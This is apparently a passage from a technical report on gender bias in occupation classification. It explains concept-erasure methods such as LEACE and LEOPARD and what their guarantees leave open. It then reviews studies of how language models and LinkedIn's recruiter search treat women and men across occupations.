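Here $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. $P$ picks out the part of the rescaled vector that is correlated with gender, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a binary attribute, if $c$ is the covariance between the vector and gender and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors, the formula becomes

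$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\; c .$$

In the example, $c$ points along (1, 1) and $\Sigma$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so LEACE subtracts $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ from both entries, while mean projection subtracts $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

| Method | (2, 1) becomes | Women's average | Men's average | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of iterative projection | (1.65, −0.41) | (0.35, −0.09) | (−0.35, 0.09) | 1.2 |
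| Mean projection | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.5 |
| LEACE | (0.8, −0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.6 |

LEACE moves the vectors less than mean projection does, but both keep the same information, the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Mean projection turns a vector into $x_1 - x_2$ times (0.5, −0.5), and LEACE into $x_1 - x_2$ times (0.8, −0.2). A linear classifier trained afterwards can rescale either one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on the results make identical predictions, as long as training doesn't penalize large weights. The choice between the methods therefore matters mainly when the classifier is not retrained.

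On the biographies, much of the gap returns when the classifier is retrained after gender is erased. *LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered the RMS gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points, the gap-share correlation from 0.867 to 0.392 and accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Orgad and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained the final layer of a classifier that had been trained on balanced data.

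Ravfogel and colleagues also retrained their classifier, but its gender gap stayed at 9.5 points. They removed up to 300 directions instead of one and looked for gender information within each occupation. LEACE's guarantee applies to all occupations pooled together and doesn't extend to any single one, such as nursing.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose that after erasure half the women have the value −1, the other half have +1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, but a probe that tests whether the value is far from zero identifies everyone correctly. Something like this happened with Ravfogel and colleagues' word embeddings, where a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still recovered gender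 with 85.0 per cent accuracy.

For the same reason, a later layer can recover gender information that was removed from an earlier one. Neural networks commonly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The distance of a value $v$ from zero is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, so a single further layer can compute it, after which even a linear probe can detect gender again. The guarantee therefore covers only decisions that a linear classifier makes directly from the erased vector. Feeding the first classifier's output probabilities into a second classifier can be enough to make the attribute recoverable.

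One response is to erase the attribute at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to vectors changed by the earlier erasures. *LEACE* tries this on language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using parts of speech instead of gender. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasure raised the information needed to encode each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, while erasing random directions had no effect. So the method is practical for large models and clearly changes what they can do. Erasing gender should damage a model's grammar less, but the experiment doesn't show how it would affect TPR gaps.

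The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained and tested on those same data must score at chance, even if a probe could still predict gender from new people's vectors. That score is therefore not evidence of privacy.

### Erasing gender overall or within each occupation

He and colleagues prove that linear erasure can't make the averages equal both across everyone and within each label, if the label is associated with the attribute and a linear classifier can still use the vectors. Take a score that helps to tell surgeons from nurses. Suppose female and male surgeons have the same average score, and so do female and male nurses. Then

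$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{women}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{men}] = \beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{surgeons}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{nurses}]\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of women who are surgeons minus the share of men who are. Erasing gender overall makes the left side zero. Since $\beta$ is not zero, surgeons and nurses must then have the same average score, and the score is useless. ∎

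The earlier example with 28 male and 3 female surgeons, and 7 male and 24 female nurses, shows how this affects errors. The text evidence averages +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses of either gender, so it averages 0.60 for men and −0.78 for women because more of the men are surgeons. If the vector contains both this evidence and the person's gender, erasing gender overall raises every woman's score by 1.38 relative to the men's. With one threshold halfway between the two professions, the classifier recognises 95 per cent of female surgeons but only 62 per cent of male ones. For nurses, it recognises 95 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women. Its overall accuracy is 68 per cent, whereas a classifier that ignored gender would be right 84 per cent of the time and have no gap.

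Real erasure methods remove one direction from hundreds and overshoot less on 28 occupations, but they do lose more accuracy when the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of this association when predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, with the writer's dialect as the protected attribute. When half the happy tweets were in African American English, repeated projection lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent and the TPR gap from 19 to 16 points. When the share was 80 per cent, the gap fell much further, from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy dropped from 84 to 67 per cent.

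An alternative from He and colleagues applies the LEACE formula to the covariance between vector and attribute within each label. The result is still a single fixed edit, so applying it doesn't require knowing a new person's label or gender. They tested it on images. In hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE, with about the same leakage among patients who shared a diagnosis. This version matches the TPR gap better, because the gap also compares people who share a label. With 28 occupations instead of two labels, it would have to remove up to 28 directions, some of them estimated from very few women or men.

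### Stronger erasure

Non-linear erasers try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for women and men, not just the average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the two distributions overlap as much as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The paper compares LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the vectors. All three started from BERT's vectors of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 per cent of the time.

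| Method | Gender predicted by a non-linear probe | Occupation accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Gap-share correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 79.5% | 15.6 points | 0.84 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 points | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 points | 0.09 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 points | 0.01 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 6.6 points | 0.10 |

With 50 dimensions, gender was almost unreadable and the gaps no longer followed the share of women. The RMS gap was still 8.2 points, however, and the classifier got nearly half the occupations wrong. Some of that gap is chance error in small occupations, and some is expected because He and colleagues' impossibility result also covers non-linear erasure. A vector that is independent of gender overall but still reveals occupation must depend on gender within at least one occupation.

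A milder setting, which keeps 250 dimensions, looks more useful. It left accuracy at 70.1 per cent and the gap at 10.6 points, and cut the correlation between gaps and gender ratios to 0.13. Few recruiters would accept losing nine points of accuracy, but the result shows that gaps can stop following gender ratios while remaining fairly large, whereas the iterative method lowered both the gap and the correlation.

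Later work has improved the trade-off. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains one network to compress each vector and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. A penalty discourages any dependence between the compressed version and gender. Because the second network receives gender as an input, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it and has more capacity for other information. On the biographies, this kept more occupation accuracy at a given level of leakage than earlier methods, including some that used the occupation labels. The paper proves that erasure would be perfect if reconstruction and independence were both perfect, but it assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to gender. Occupation is related to gender, which violates this assumption, though small violations did only slight damage in the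 paper's simulations.

A method can reduce leakage without narrowing the gaps, so these newer methods need both measurements. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measured both for the tweets and found that non-linear erasure narrowed the TPR gap between dialects. At any given level of unfairness, vectors from a DeepSeek language model kept more accuracy than BERT's, which the paper attributes to a cleaner separation of dialect from sentiment.

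### Erasure in larger models

BERT is small and old, so the results above might not carry over to later models. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) applied linear erasure to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a multilingual version of BERT, using biographies in English, German and French. Its basic method removes the directions that covary most with gender, which for a binary attribute is the same as mean projection. The table gives the TPR gap in points before and after erasure, with the eraser fitted to biographies in the same language.

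| Model | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 15.4 → 13.5 | 27.6 → 27.3 | 22.8 → 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 → 13.0 | 26.8 → 21.6 | 25.0 → 19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 → 12.7 | 23.3 → 23.3 | 23.1 → 18.2 |

Erasing gender information barely changed the English gaps, and it lowered the two larger models' English accuracy by 2.1 and 2.7 points. The gaps narrowed in French for all three models, but in German only for Llama. An eraser fitted to English did not narrow Llama's German and French gaps, so a fix developed in one language may not work in another. Shao and colleagues also combined erasers fitted to several languages, but Llama's English gap was still 13.2 points, no better than with the simple method.

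LEACE would probably do little better here once the occupation classifier was retrained, because it removes the same direction. Iterative nullspace projection also had almost no effect on Llama's English gap, which went from 13.7 to 13.9 points. Ravfogel and colleagues had halved BERT's gap with the same method. The most likely reasons for the difference are the number of directions removed and whether the gender classifiers were trained within single occupations. Larger models don't seem to make linear erasure more effective, although these two models are well behind current ones.

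### Vectors that are fair for every task

Companies often compute vectors once and reuse them for many purposes, so making them fair in advance would be convenient. If the vectors are independent of gender, any classifier built on them selects the same share of women as of men. But the TPR gap can still be large, as in the earlier example of 80 male and 20 female surgeons. A gap is possible even when equal numbers of women and men are qualified.

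Suppose the vectors have only two possible values, A and B, and consider 280 female and 280 male applicants for some job.

| | Women with A | Women with B | Men with A | Men with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 90 | 190 | 90 | 190 |
| Qualified | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Gender cannot be predicted from the vector. Among applicants with A, 100 out of 180 are qualified, compared with 100 out of 380 among those with B. The most accurate classifier therefore selects everyone with A and no one with B. It selects 90 per cent of the qualified women and 10 per cent of the qualified men.

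The same vectors might give no gap for another job. Whether they do depends on who is qualified, and nobody can know that for every future task. Only vectors that are the same for everybody could never produce such a gap. Erasing gender within each occupation has the same limitation, because it only protects against gaps in predicting the occupations used to fit the eraser. There could still be a large gap when someone reuses the vectors to predict seniority, for example.

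### Adjusting the thresholds instead

If the aim is equal TPRs, a developer can leave the vectors alone and set a separate cut-off for each gender.

In the surgeon example, the classifier that uses gender correctly labels 95 per cent of male surgeons and 48 per cent of female ones. Suppose it labels a man a surgeon only if his probability is above 80 per cent, and a woman only if hers is above 11 per cent. These cut-offs exactly cancel the difference in occupation odds, and all four TPRs become 84 per cent. The man and woman with equally strong texts but probabilities of 92 and 25 per cent are now both labelled surgeons. Accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, the same as for a classifier that does not use gender.

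Cheng and colleagues brought the RMS gap on the biographies to zero this way, which no erasure method has done, but the norm correlation remained. The cut-offs can also be unreliable. A validation set with a tenth of the corpus contains about 14 female rappers, too few to set a reliable cut-off.

Using separate thresholds for women and men is difficult in practice because the system must know each person's gender when it makes the decision. An eraser needs gender labels only while it is being fitted, and Romanov and colleagues' penalty needs only names, and only during training. They note that American anti-discrimination law limits the use of protected attributes in employment, even to reduce bias. Guessing gender from names is a poor solution, since a system that mistakes a woman called Alex for a man will apply the wrong threshold to her. The method also has no threshold for people who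 are neither women nor men.

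## Do large language models that judge biographies and résumés show the same pattern?

Large language models partly show the same pattern. When they guess occupations from biographies, they are right more often for women in some occupations and for men in others, but recent studies don't report whether these gaps follow the share of women in each occupation. The pattern is clearest when a model invents people and chooses their gender itself. Recent models write about women more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest, yet the carpenters and mechanics they invent are still mostly men. Audits of hiring tools differ on which gender the tools favour, partly because many audits report only an average.

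### Average preference and variation by occupation

An audit can measure whether a model favours one gender on average, or whether its preference changes with the share of women in an occupation. In this invented example, three models select candidates for interview from identical résumés, half with a woman's name and half with a man's. The last three columns give the women's invitation rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

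| Occupation | Share of women | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 10% | +2 | +6 | −8 |
| Accountant | 50% | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Nurse | 90% | +10 | +6 | +8 |

Model A favours women in all three jobs and still favours them least among mechanics. For an occupation $o$ in which the share of women is $s_o$, all three models fit

$$D_o = a + b\,(s_o - 0.5),$$

where $D_o$ is the difference in invitation rates, $a$ is the average preference and $b$ is how strongly the preference varies with the share of women. Model A has $a = 6$ and $b = 10$, Model B has 6 and 0, and Model C has 0 and 20.

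An audit that reports only the average can't distinguish Model A from Model B, and it would pass Model C, which disadvantages female mechanics and male nurses. The result also depends on which jobs are tested, so two auditors who both measured Model C correctly would reach opposite conclusions if one tested mechanics and the other tested nurses.

### Llama on the biographies

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to identify people's occupations from biographies in a small version of the Bias in Bios corpus. They did not train the model on the task. Its accuracy was 72.4 per cent overall, 69.2 per cent for men and 76.4 per cent for women.

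That 7.2-point difference isn't a TPR gap, because women and men have different jobs. If women are more often in occupations that are easier to classify, the model's overall accuracy will be higher for women even if it is equally accurate for women and men within each job. Lin and colleagues also report a TPR gap of 6.05 points, presumably the average over occupations, and an RMS gap of 28.5 points.

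If 6.05 is a plain average of the 28 gaps, Llama must have recognised women more often in some occupations and men more often in others, with large gaps that mostly cancelled out. If every gap had favoured the same gender, the RMS could have been at most 23, which is lower than the reported figure. That maximum would require one gap of 100 points, one of 69 and 26 of zero.

Such gaps would be expected if errors followed gender ratios, but they could also follow another pattern. Lin and colleagues don't report the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women, which De-Arteaga and colleagues found to be above 0.8 for their classifiers on full biographies. The closest evidence is An and colleagues' experiment with first names, in which more feminine names made Llama 3.1 better at recognising dietitians and worse at recognising pastors. Both results are consistent with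 errors following gender ratios, but two occupations are too few to establish that pattern.

Lin and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by changing the prompt and by altering the model. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1, with gaps in percentage points.

| Change | Accuracy | Average gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 6.1 | 28.5 |
| Asking the model to be fair | 73.7% | 7.3 | 28.9 |
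| Asking which answers rest on invalid assumptions | 76.5% | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| A prompt based on a causal model of bias | 77.1% | 5.7 | 30.4 |
| Fixing selected neurons | 71.2% | 1.4 | 6.5 |

All three prompts raised accuracy, but none narrowed the gaps much. The last method changes some of the numbers, called neurons, that enter the model's final layer just before it chooses a word. To find which ones to change, the researchers gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in a person's gender and had it choose a stereotyped word to describe the person. They raised each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the difference between the model's choices for men and women. They then set the neurons with the largest effect to a constant.

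An RMS gap of 6.5 points is about as small as any erasure method achieved on the biographies, and those methods got nearly half the occupations wrong. The result also suggests that little of the original 28.5-point gap was due to chance. Chance error from a small test set should affect both versions of the model, so if it were large, the second gap would be unlikely to be as low as 6.5 points.

The improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the same treatment cut the RMS gap from 25.6 to 10.5 points, but the published accuracies are inconsistent. The treated model's accuracy was 70.0 per cent for men, 79.4 for women and 75.0 overall, which would require 53 per cent of the biographies to be about women, while the figures for the untreated model imply 45 per cent.

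### Sixteen open models

A second study has more models but a less suitable measure. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, tested 16 openly available language models on 30,000 of the biographies. The researchers, from two American universities and a medical school, gave each model a biography and the list of 28 occupations, and restricted its answer to that list. To measure fairness, they compared the occupations that a model predicted for women with those it predicted for men:

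$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\,\bigl|\,P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man})\,\bigr| .$$

The result is 0 if the model assigns the same mix of occupations to both genders and 100 per cent if the two mixes have no occupation in common.

| Model | Accuracy | Difference in predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |
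| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |

Like group parity, this measure doesn't use people's actual occupations. Nurses make up about 9.4 per cent of the women in the corpus and 0.8 per cent of the men, so even a model that classified everyone correctly would have a difference of at least 8.6 points. A model that called everyone a professor would have a difference of zero. The figures therefore can't show whether any of the 16 models makes more errors on the minority gender.

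The choice of measure matters in practice because Kher and colleagues designed their method to help an organisation choose a model while using it. The method scores each model by its accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the difference, and the user sets a higher $\lambda$ the more fairness matters. Gemma2-9B scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 2.8, and Qwen3-8B when it is between 2.8 and 5.1. Above that, SmolLM2-1.7B scores highest, although it gets seven occupations in ten wrong. A recruiter who cared a great deal about fairness would therefore choose a model that misclassifies most candidates of both genders. Kher and colleagues point out that their method also works with equality of opportunity, which would suit this purpose better.

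None of the models in either study has more than 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### When the model chooses the gender

When a model invents a person with a given job, there is no real candidate to judge, so the description reflects only the model's own associations. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. They inferred each character's gender from pronouns and titles. The researchers work at universities and at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and De-Arteaga also led the original biographies study.

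On average, the models wrote about women more often than about men, even in mostly male occupations, and the imbalance was greater in the newer models. Mickel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have intervened to increase the representation of women. The stories in Chen, Zhan and colleagues' study had a similar imbalance.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) looked for when in training the tilt appears. They used OLMo 3 7B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published a copy of the model from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it first on example instructions and answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

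At each stage, the researchers had the model write stories about people in 15 occupations, 9,600 stories in all, and used another language model to infer each character's gender. The table compares the odds of a female character with the base model's odds.

| After training on | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
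| Better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

Multiplying the odds by 3.14 changes the share of women much more in some occupations than in others. If 20 per cent of the characters in an occupation were women, the share would rise to 44 per cent, but a share of 2 per cent would rise only to 6 per cent. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, 0.016 times as high for mechanics and 0.006 times as high for carpenters, so almost all carpenters could still be men even if training tripled the odds.

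This is Model A's situation, an average tilt towards women on top of strong variation by occupation. The odds ratios alone don't prove it, because the researchers' regression applies the same multiplier to every occupation and so assumes their order stays the same. The separate results for each occupation are better evidence. Compared with US labour statistics, the model over-represented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the excess grew with each stage.

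A change in the prompt may explain part of the rise after the first stage. The base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person account to continue, whereas they told the later versions to write a story. The later versions all had the same prompt, but their intervals overlap so much that the further increases could be chance.

The example answers don't explain the tilt either. They contain only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and they mostly associate the 15 occupations with men. Gadhia and colleagues could therefore identify roughly when the change happens but not what causes it.

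### More women, described differently

A model can write more female characters and still describe women and men differently. For each occupation, Mickel and colleagues identified the words that distinguished stories about women from stories about men. In GPT-4o-mini's stories about engineers, *empowered* and *young* were typical of women, and *startup* and *technical* were typical of men.

They then compared these words with the ones the same model used when they explicitly asked for a woman or a man. The distance from one set of words $C$ to another set $T$ is

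$$CH(C, T) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\ \min_{t \in T} d(c, t),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two words' embeddings. In other words, it is the average distance from each word in $C$ to its nearest neighbour in $T$. If the words for a model's unprompted women are closer to its words for requested women than to those for requested men, the model has the same picture of women whether or not anyone mentions gender. This was generally the case, and the effect was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5.

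When Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, the later training stages made OLMo's stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first of these stages, but not measurably more varied than the base model's after the other two. Although the model came to write about women more often, its stories about them gained less variety than its stories about men.

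Writing about imaginary people is a different task from judging real ones. A model that invents many female engineers may or may not be more likely to invite one to an interview. The writing experiments are relevant mainly because they show that a model can have an average preference that also varies by occupation, and that training can change the average without removing the variation.

### Does the prompt change the pattern?

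An employer who uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, so changing the prompt may be the only remedy. *Bias after Prompting*, a paper from Apple, found that a model's preferences across 40 occupations in WinoBias were nearly the same before and after prompting. The paper also tested prompts with 20 to 100 solved examples, varying how many of them agreed with stereotypes and which occupations they included. These examples could reduce the bias, but its correlation with the original bias was still at least 0.90. In the formula for the three invented models, $b$ gets smaller but doesn't reach zero.

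The clarity of the text affected the gap between pronouns more than most of the prompts did. When Llama 3 70B received instructions without examples, the average difference between male and female pronouns was 17.1 points on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person, and 2.7 points on sentences with only one correct reading. The explanation based on occupation odds predicts that the gap will also be larger for less clear biographies.

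Prompts intended to reduce bias had unpredictable effects. Lin and colleagues tested two of them on a version of WinoBias in which the model fills in a missing pronoun. The table shows how much more often each model chose the stereotypical pronoun than the opposite one, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to be fair | Asked which answers rest on invalid assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
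| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 16.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 92.4 | 77.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 | 42.4 | 6.1 |

Asking for fairness reduced Llama 3.1's bias but nearly doubled Mistral's. Asking about invalid assumptions almost tripled Llama 3.1's bias and removed most of Mistral's, although Mistral then gave neither pronoun 7 per cent of the time. On the biographies, however, this second prompt slightly reduced Llama 3.1's RMS gap. A prompt that reduces bias for one model and task may therefore increase it for another, so an employer would have to test it on the model and jobs in question.

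### German job titles

The gendered form of a job title can be enough to change a language model's answer. Survey researchers ask people what they do and convert the reply into a standard occupation code, which is slow to do by hand. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) tested whether language models could suggest the codes. They compared male and female forms of German job titles, such as *Autor* and *Autorin*, which both mean "author" and should have the same code.

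Depending on the model, 54 to 82 per cent of the titles received a different list of five suggestions when the gender changed. That figure exaggerates the practical problem, because two lists can differ in fifth place while both include the right code. A better measure is how often the list includes the right code. GPT included it most often, 62 per cent of the time, but did better with female forms by up to 18 percentage points. IBM's model included it 51 per cent of the time and was largely balanced. The models from Alibaba and Google and the small model MiniLM included it about 50 per cent of the time. Their gaps were under 10 points and changed direction, so Kononykhina and colleagues suspect the gaps are due to chance.

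The most accurate model therefore also had the clearest bias. In a German biography, this effect would add to any others. An employer could avoid it by removing the gendered endings, as Leininger and colleagues did, before asking a model to classify the text.

### Ranking candidates for recruiters

Results from experiments with résumés and real recruitment tools differ on which gender benefits. Gadhia and colleagues describe JobFair, a 2024 benchmark in which commercial language models ranked résumés. The models consistently ranked women higher across several industries, possibly because later training had overcompensated for an earlier bias.

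An audit of LinkedIn Talent Search, which gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates for a vacancy, found the opposite at the top of the search results. According to LinkedIn's published account, a search engine first collects a pool of relevant people, and machine-learned models then score each person on how well qualified they are and how likely they are to reply. This differs from asking a language model to assess a résumé, but the results affect real people's chances of being hired.

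In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the system without LinkedIn's knowledge, using a basic recruiter's account. They collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and these inferences matched manual labels for 95 per cent of the 5,700 people they checked.

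LinkedIn had reported in 2019 that it adjusts the ranking by gender. If women are a share $p$ of the pool, the number of women among the first $k$ candidates should be between $pk$ rounded down and $pk$ rounded up. With 30 per cent women in the pool, the first page of 25 should include seven or eight. The audit measured departures from this target by the skew,

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \ln\frac{\text{share of the group in the first } k}{\text{share of the group in the pool}} .$$

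If only five of the first 25 are women, their skew is $\ln(0.20/0.30) = -0.41$ and men's is $\ln(0.80/0.70) = +0.13$.

In nearly every search where the researchers could see most of the pool, women were under-represented on the first page. The imbalance had almost disappeared after about 75 candidates, but recruiters start at the top and may stop early. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 places.

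LinkedIn reported an average skew of −0.011 for the worse-off gender over the first 100 candidates. Behzad and colleagues found significantly worse results at the end of each of the first four pages. The comparison is too strict for the first page, because the numbers of women and men must be whole and may not match the pool's proportions exactly. With 30 per cent women in the pool, the best possible result there for the worse-off gender is −0.03. After the researchers subtracted this unavoidable skew, women were still clearly under-represented at the very top.

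They found no relation between the skew and women's share of the pool. This is the closest any of these hiring studies comes to testing for the pattern in the biographies, but it is weak evidence. The detailed analysis of skew covers only 12 searches, so a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant. LinkedIn's adjustment is also designed to match women's share in every pool, so it should weaken any such relation even if the underlying scores contain one.

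More importantly, the audit doesn't check how the pool was selected. If the search engine is more likely to miss female surgeons than male ones, women's share of the pool will be too low before the ranking starts. A ranking that kept the pool's proportions would have zero skew but still underrepresent women. A TPR gap in an occupation classifier would cause this kind of error, so the audit can't rule out such a gap.

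### Why the studies disagree

The table compares who did each study and what could reveal gender to the system.

| Study | Who did it | Source of gender | Average result | Variation by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | University and phone maker | Real biographies | More accurate for women | Large gaps in both directions |
| Mickel and colleagues | Universities and non-profit | Chosen by the model | More women | Women outnumber men on average even in mostly male jobs |
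| Gadhia and colleagues | Universities | Chosen by the model | More women | Very strong |
| *Bias after Prompting* | Apple | Pronouns | Usually more accurate for men | Strong, and follows stereotypes |
| Behzad and colleagues | Universities | Real profiles | Fewer women near the top | None found |

Some of the disagreement about averages comes from the choice of occupations. In WinoBias only the pronoun changes, so a model that is more accurate with male pronouns is responding to the pronoun. In the biographies, models' higher accuracy on women depends partly on which jobs the women have. Llama models can therefore do better on men in WinoBias and on women in the biographies without contradiction. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly by how the base model treated them, so their average is specific to that list. However, the base model over-represented women in nearly all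 of the 84 occupations they considered.

LinkedIn's candidates differ in much more than a name or a pronoun, including experience and how often they reply to recruiters, and any of these differences could explain the under-representation of women. The audit measures what recruiters see, which is the right measure for a regulator, but it can't show whether the system reacts to gender itself.

The models also differ in how much training they have had after pretraining. If that training shifts a model towards women, as it seems to have done with OLMo, audits of older and newer models will find different averages even with the same résumés. The variation by occupation seems more stable, since it persisted through every stage of OLMo's training and every kind of prompt in the Apple study.

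An experiment that reported both quantities would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same résumés under women's and men's names for each of the 28 occupations in the Bias in Bios corpus. If about half the applicants received an invitation, roughly 560 applications per gender in each occupation would measure the difference in invitation rates with a standard error of three percentage points. The total would be about 31,000 decisions, far fewer than in An and colleagues' experiment. That would be enough to detect a slope like Model A's, unless the model's gender preferences also varied widely between occupations for reasons unrelated to the share of women.
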